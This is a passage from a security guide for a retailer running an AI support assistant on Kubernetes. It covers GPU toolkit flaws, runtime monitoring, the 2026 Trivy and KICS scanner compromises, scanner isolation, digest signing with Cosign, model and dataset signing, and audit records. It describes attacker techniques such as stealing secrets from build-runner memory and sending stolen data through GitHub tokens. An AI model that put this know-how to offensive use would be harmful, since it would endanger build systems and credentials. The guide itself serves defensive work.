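When a container that needs an NVIDIA GPU starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access to the host's GPU devices and driver files. The toolkit does this with high privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can let a malicious image take over the host and reach the other containers there. Version 1.17.8 fixed one such flaw, CVE-2025-23266.

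A scan of the retailer's image can't find a flaw like this. The image contains GPU libraries, but the toolkit and the driver are on the host, so rebuilding the image doesn't fix the flaw. The team should record the versions of the driver, the toolkit and the container runtime on every GPU machine and compare them with the vendors' security bulletins. If an operator installed the toolkit, the host's package list may not include it, so the team has to check the operator's version and images too. On a managed service, the retailer should find out whether it or the cloud provider updates this software.

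The flaw matters most where the retailer runs code it doesn't trust, such as when it first loads a downloaded model. That job should run on a separate machine with no other workloads.

### What runtime monitoring adds and costs

Runtime monitoring tracks what containers do, including which programs they start, which files they open and where they connect. It can catch an attack that uses a flaw scanners can't yet detect. Unit 42 reports that attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, within two days of its disclosure on 3 December 2025. A weekly image scan could have come too late, but runtime monitoring can flag a web server that suddenly starts a command shell, whichever flaw the attacker used.

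Kubernetes audit logs add to this a record of requests to the Kubernetes API. They can show a token being used from an unfamiliar address or an account changing its own role. Unit 42 warns that some clusters run with audit logging off, so the retailer should confirm that logging is on before it needs the logs.

Some common warning signs work poorly on machine learning clusters. Unit 42 lists sustained high processor use as a sign of cryptocurrency mining, but fine-tuning keeps processors and GPUs busy for hours too. The attackers in the second Ray campaign also held their use to about 60%. On one cluster their miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity. Comparing the driver's GPU use readings with the job schedule is more informative, because a GPU that is busy when nobody has scheduled a job needs an explanation.

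A narrow rule can also miss attacks. Unit 42's sample search matches `curl` and `wget` commands that mention the token file, so another program could read the file without matching. An alert on any unexpected read of the file would cover more cases, but it would also raise more false alarms from programs that legitimately use their tokens. Unit 42's article gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for its products.

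Monitoring takes computing time on every machine, and staff have to investigate its alerts. The retailer can measure the computing overhead by running the same fine-tuning job several times with and without the monitor. If a ten-hour job takes 18 minutes longer, the overhead is 3%. Thirty alerts a week at 20 minutes each would take ten hours of staff time, which may well be the larger burden. Monitors can also stop suspicious pods automatically, but a false alarm could then end a training run after nine hours. The team should therefore begin with alerts only and later allow automatic stops for a few clear cases, such as a shell in the public model server.

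### An order for the retailer

1. Before the cluster gets a public address, list every service that outsiders could reach and try each one without a login. The security company Wiz found that new clusters on Microsoft's and Amazon's managed services come under attack within 18 and 28 minutes on average, as van Klinken reports.
2. Work out the full reach of the accounts behind the notebooks, the schedulers and the model server, then remove the bindings that connect them to secrets or other namespaces. Repeat this whenever someone installs an operator or changes a role.
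3. Check the GPU software, the kubelet settings and the operating system on every machine. This comes before any untrusted model runs on the cluster.
4. Turn on audit logging and store the logs outside the cluster, where an intruder with cluster rights can't delete them.
5. Compare the cluster with the repository every day and run a live scanner every week, with an extra scan during the monthly fine-tuning job. An engineer should either undo each unexplained difference or add it to the files.
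6. Add runtime monitoring, starting with the public model server and the notebooks. To test it, start a harmless shell in the server's container and see whether anyone responds.

If the retailer has only a day to spend, it should spend it on the first two checks, which need no new software.

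## Protecting the scanners and proving what was scanned

In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, the scanner the retailer runs on its images and manifests, and used it to steal credentials from build systems. A team that relies on scan results has to protect the scanner itself and be able to show that a result belongs to the image that is running.

### The Trivy compromise

Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, traces the attack to late February in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated builds on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced some but not all of its credentials, so the attackers kept some access.

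On 19 March the attackers used the project's own release process to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a ready-made step for running Trivy in GitHub's build service, and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs it. As a result, even a pipeline that used an old version tag could run the attackers' code without anyone having edited it. The code collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets. The normal scan still ran, so users saw the output they expected.

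On 22 March the attackers pushed two more malicious images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, straight to Docker Hub. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the project's security advisory, lists when each component was available:

| Component | From (UTC) | Until (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 |
| `setup-trivy` | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 |
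| `trivy-action` | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 |
| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 |

Aqua's timeline puts containment at 20:38 on 19 March, nine hours before the last malicious `trivy-action` tag was removed. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a single window for Docker Hub, from the evening of 19 March to the early morning of 23 March. A team that can't tell exactly when it downloaded Trivy should assume the longest window and replace its credentials.

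Accounts also differ on why the first clean-up failed. According to the advisory, the project replaced its credentials over several days, and the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new ones. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* argues that the project most likely never replaced its automation account's token, which stayed valid for another 20 days. If the retailer ever has to replace exposed credentials, it should revoke them all before issuing new ones, then try the old ones to confirm that they no longer work.

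### The Checkmarx images

Checkmarx, the maker of KICS, was one of the companies that lost credentials. Checkmarx (2026) reports that attackers entered its GitHub repositories on 19 March as a result of the Trivy attack. On 22 April someone used valid Checkmarx credentials to push malicious KICS images to Docker Hub.

The altered KICS still scanned files correctly, but it encrypted the results and sent them to the attackers. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) notes that KICS results routinely contain secrets, names of cloud resources and details of internal networks. If the retailer had scanned the fine-tuning manifest with the cloud key in it, the attackers might have received the key and a list of the job's other weaknesses. Scan reports therefore need the same access restrictions as the systems they describe.

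Docker found that the attackers had overwritten five existing tags, including `latest` and `v2.1.20`, although Checkmarx states that the malicious files did not override known safe versions. The older images still existed under their digests, but anyone who requested `v2.1.20` by tag during the attack received the malicious one. Checkmarx says the exposure lasted from 12:31 to 12:59 UTC, while Wiz's *Checkmarx KICS and Bitwarden CLI compromised in fresh supply chain attack* puts the removal at about 18:20. It is safer to search download logs up to the later time.

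### Why attackers target scanners

A scanner runs automatically on every build, so a malicious release reaches thousands of machines without anyone deciding to install it. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* reports more than five million total downloads from the KICS repository.

Scanners also run alongside valuable credentials. A build job often has permission to push and deploy images, and a scanner for a live cluster may be able to read objects in every namespace. Malware is also harder to notice in a scanner, because secret scanners normally open key files and unpack archives.

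### Isolating a scanner

According to the Trivy advisory, users who referenced the image by digest were not affected. However, anything a pinned component downloads has to be pinned too. Versions of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 fetched `setup-trivy` by tag, so a team that had pinned one of those versions to an exact commit could still receive the malicious installer. Malicious copies can also remain in local caches and registry mirrors after the original is gone, and Docker advises deleting them.

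A pinned scanner still needs a current advisory database, which the team can update separately. The seven-day wait for new releases works well for the scanner itself, since version 0.69.4 was online for just over three hours.

The scan should run in its own job on a separate machine, with no credentials for pushing or deploying images. Withholding a secret from the scan step alone isn't enough, because on GitHub's hosted machines the malicious code read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the whole job. The scan job needs only a short-lived credential for reading the image, which the download step can use before the scanner starts.

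Checkmarx recommends allowing build machines to connect only to approved addresses. This would have blocked the main route in the Trivy attack, which sent the stolen data to a misspelled version of Aqua's domain. It might not have blocked the fallback, because many build systems have to allow connections to GitHub. If the malware found a suitable GitHub token, the fallback used it to upload the data to a public repository in the victim's account.

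It is safer to give the scanner no network connection while it can read the image:

```sh
TRIVY="aquasec/trivy@$TRIVY_DIGEST"
mkdir cache out || exit 1

# Network access, but no image to read
for db in --download-db-only --download-java-db-only; do
  docker run --rm -v "$PWD/cache:/cache" "$TRIVY" \
    image "$db" --cache-dir /cache || exit 1
done

# An image to read, but no network access
docker run --rm --network none \
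  -v "$PWD/cache:/cache" -v "$PWD/out:/out" \
  -v "$PWD/image.tar:/image.tar:ro" "$TRIVY" \
  image --input /image.tar --scanners vuln --list-all-pkgs \
  --skip-db-update --skip-java-db-update --offline-scan \
  --cache-dir /cache --format json --output /out/scan.json || exit 1
```

An earlier step downloads the image by digest and saves it as `image.tar`. The job has to record that digest, because a report on a saved file may not include it. The job should also delete the cache after each run, since a malicious scanner could hide data there and send it out during the next download. The scanner's container should never have access to the Docker socket, which lets a program control the other containers on the machine.

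Isolation protects the credentials, but a malicious scanner could still leave out findings. A second scanner can expose missing findings and lets the team keep scanning if it has to withdraw the first. It would not have revealed the credential theft in the Trivy or KICS compromises, because both tools kept producing normal results. The second scanner also needs the same isolation, because a team that used Trivy and KICS together would have had two compromised scanners within five weeks.

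### Tying a scan result to the running image

To stop an image from running on the strength of another image's scan, the retailer can connect build, scan and deployment through the digest:

1. The build job pushes the image to the registry and records its digest.
2. The job signs the digest. It also attaches a provenance attestation, a signed statement of how, from what and by whom the image was made. This names the source repository, the commit and the build process.
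3. The scan job fetches the image by that digest and scans it. A separate step checks that the scan finished and signs the result as another attestation for the same digest. The scanner must not have access to the signing credentials, or a compromised scanner could approve any image.
4. Before deployment, a program checks the signature and both attestations.
5. Admission control repeats the checks and refuses everything else.

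Cosign, an open-source tool, can sign the digest without a permanent key. The build service proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes. After signing, Cosign records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed to make later changes detectable. This also makes the name of the retailer's build process public, so a company that wants to keep that name private can use its own key instead.

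The check before deployment could look like this:

```sh
IMAGE="registry.example/support-assistant@$DIGEST"

cosign verify --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  --certificate-identity "$BUILD_WORKFLOW" "$IMAGE" || exit 1

cosign verify-attestation --type slsaprovenance1 \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  --certificate-identity "$BUILD_WORKFLOW" "$IMAGE" > provenance.json || exit 1

cosign verify-attestation --type vuln \
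  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  --certificate-identity "$SCAN_WORKFLOW" "$IMAGE" > scan.json || exit 1
```

These commands confirm who signed each statement but don't check its contents, so a signed report with ten critical findings still passes. A further step has to compare the two files with the retailer's rules, such as the expected repository, the maximum age of the scan and the findings that block a release.

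A digest can also refer to an index that lists a separate image for each type of processor. If the scanner scanned only the image for Intel and AMD processors but the cluster runs the ARM image, the index digest still matches even though nobody scanned the ARM image. The team should scan every image in the index or publish only the one it needs.

### Refusing unverified images

Kubernetes can require a digest without any add-on:

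```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-digest
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image.contains('@sha256:')) &&
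      (!has(object.spec.initContainers) ||
      object.spec.initContainers.all(c, c.image.contains('@sha256:')))
    message: Every image needs a digest
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: require-digest
spec:
  policyName: require-digest
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
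      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: In
        values: [serving, training]
```

The rule applies to pods, so it also covers those that a controller creates from a `PyTorchJob` or another custom resource. It doesn't cover debugging containers attached to a running pod, which need their own rule. The retailer should start with `Warn` instead of `Deny` to find out what the rule would block.

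Checking signatures at admission requires an add-on, such as Kyverno or Sigstore's policy-controller. The team has to decide whether the cluster accepts or refuses new pods when the add-on is down. If it accepts them, an attacker can bypass the check by crashing the add-on. If it refuses them, a failed machine can take the assistant offline because replacement pods can't start. For the serving namespace, refusing is reasonable if the retailer runs several copies of the add-on and has a logged emergency procedure.

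### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed the content and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the content is safe. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project behind a widely used provenance standard, describes 84 malicious packages published under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All of them had provenance that pointed to the correct repository and build process, because the attackers had got their code into the genuine release job.

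| Malicious release | How it was published | Would a check of its origin have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Through the project's own release process | Probably not |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Directly to Docker Hub, with stolen credentials | Probably |
| KICS images of 22 April | From another source repository, with stolen credentials | Yes, if the check required Checkmarx's repository |
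| TanStack packages | From the genuine release job | No |

The Trivy advisory lists a signature among the malicious files for version 0.69.4. Its instructions for checking an older version are to verify the signature and compare the signing date with the date of the attack. They accept a signature from any identity within Aqua's GitHub organisation. For its own images, the retailer should accept only signatures from one exact build process, so that a stolen token for another project can't produce an acceptable signature.

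Provenance helped in the KICS case even though the attackers had valid credentials. Docker began its review within about half an hour of the push. It found no matching release in Checkmarx's repository, and the provenance listed a different repository that was only a day old.

The verification tool can itself have flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22703 trivy* (2026) describes a flaw that made Cosign accept any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39395 trivy* (2026) describes a second flaw, which affected how Cosign checked attestations. The team should keep Cosign up to date and regularly test that it rejects an unsigned image and one signed by the wrong identity.

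### Signing models and datasets

A model usually consists of several files, so a signing tool lists the files with a hash of each, then signs the list. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025. The tool can sign any folder, including one that holds a dataset. Signing is voluntary, and many downloadable models have no signature.

To verify a signed model, the retailer goes through these steps:

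1. It gets the developer's public key or signing identity from somewhere other than the model's repository, because an intruder there could replace both the model and the key.
2. The tool checks the signature on the list, hashes every file and compares the results. An unlisted file should also cause a failure, since an attacker could leave the weights alone and add a Python script beside them.
3. The server loads the model from the same copy, which nobody can write to after the check.

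Reading 16 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes about half a minute, so the server can repeat the check at every start. This is essential if the weights are on a storage volume, because admission control checks only the image.

If the base model is unsigned, the retailer can scan and test it, then add its own signature to the approved copy. That signature shows that nobody has altered the model since approval, but not who made it. After AI agents broke into part of its production systems in July 2026, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications) in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

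The retailer should sign the exact export of the fine-tuning data that the training job reads. Exporting the same 50,000 records in a different order produces a different digest. Removing one customer's records after a deletion request also changes the digest, and the new version then needs its own scans and signature.

The training job can sign an attestation that links the digests of the dataset and base model to the digest of the new weights. SLSA's provenance format can describe training as a kind of build. Training on GPUs often gives slightly different weights each time, so a second run may not reproduce the digest. Trust in the attestation therefore depends on trust in the machine that made it.

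### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials extends an SBOM to models and datasets. CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since version 1.5, from 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0, from 2024. A CycloneDX entry for the retailer's weights might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "support-assistant-weights",
  "version": "2026-10",
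  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "WEIGHTS_HASH" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "base-8b",
      "version": "FULL_COMMIT_HASH"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "support-records-2026-09" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The dataset has a separate entry with its own hash. If the retailer later discovers that a supplier's conversations were poisoned, it can search these files for every model trained on those conversations. The search will miss any model whose file doesn't list the dataset. Both formats make most training details optional, so a valid file from a model's developer may contain no information about the data.

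An ordinary vulnerability scanner can't do much with these entries, because advisory databases don't list poisoned datasets. The entries are mainly useful for tracing a problem after someone has found it.

### When to scan again

Rescanning an unchanged image for secrets with the same rules gives the same result, but its vulnerability results go out of date as new CVEs appear. At the 2025 rate, there are about 4,000 new CVEs every 30 days, though few will affect the retailer.

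| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The advisory database | The vulnerability lookup, every day for all running images |
| The image | All image scans |
| The scanner or its rules | Scans of running images and of models in use |
| The dataset, base model or training method | Record checks and behavioural tests |
| A manifest, role or add-on | Configuration scan and live cluster checks |
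| The scanner turns out to have been compromised | Every scan by the affected version |

A new scanner version can find problems that earlier versions missed. When an update lets a model-file scanner recognise another kind of malicious file, the retailer should run the new version on the base model it downloaded six months earlier.

Admission control checks a pod only when somebody creates or changes it. A pod that started in July can still be running in October with a flaw published in August, so the daily lookup has to cover running images as well as new ones. A strict limit on the age of scan results can also keep pods from restarting. If the cluster refuses images whose latest scan is more than seven days old and the daily job has been failing for eight days, a pod that moves to another machine won't start. The team should get an alert after the first failed day.

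### The record an auditor should ask for

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of each image, model and dataset, and the commit of each manifest |
| Tool | Scanner name, version and digest; date of the advisory database; rules or thresholds that the team changed |
| Result | Full report, start and end times, number of packages or records read |
| Failed scans | Every scan that crashed, timed out or skipped files, and what the team did about it |
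| Origin | Verified signatures and attestations, with the identity that signed them |
| Exceptions | Finding, digest, reason, owner, approver and expiry date |

The auditor should start from the cluster, because an image that nobody scanned won't appear in the scan records. This command lists the images in use:

```sh
kubectl get pods -A -o jsonpath='{range .items[*].status.containerStatuses[*]}{.imageID}{"\n"}{end}' | sort -u
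```

The same command with `initContainerStatuses` covers containers that run before the main one. The auditor can then pick several digests and ask for the matching reports. For the retailer's assistant, the auditor should also follow the chain back from the image to the weights, the training run and the dataset, and ask for the scan results at each step. The auditor should verify at least one signature from scratch on their own machine.

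The auditor should check for failed scans by comparing the number of results with the number expected. If the retailer ran a daily lookup on 20 images for 90 days, there should be 1,800 results. If there are only 1,740, the auditor should ask which 60 are missing and whether they all concern the same image.

Each exception should be owned by a named person rather than a shared mailbox, so that someone can explain the decision. When an exception expires, the finding should block the next release until the owner fixes it or someone else approves an extension. An auditor can test this by looking for expired exceptions on images that are still running.
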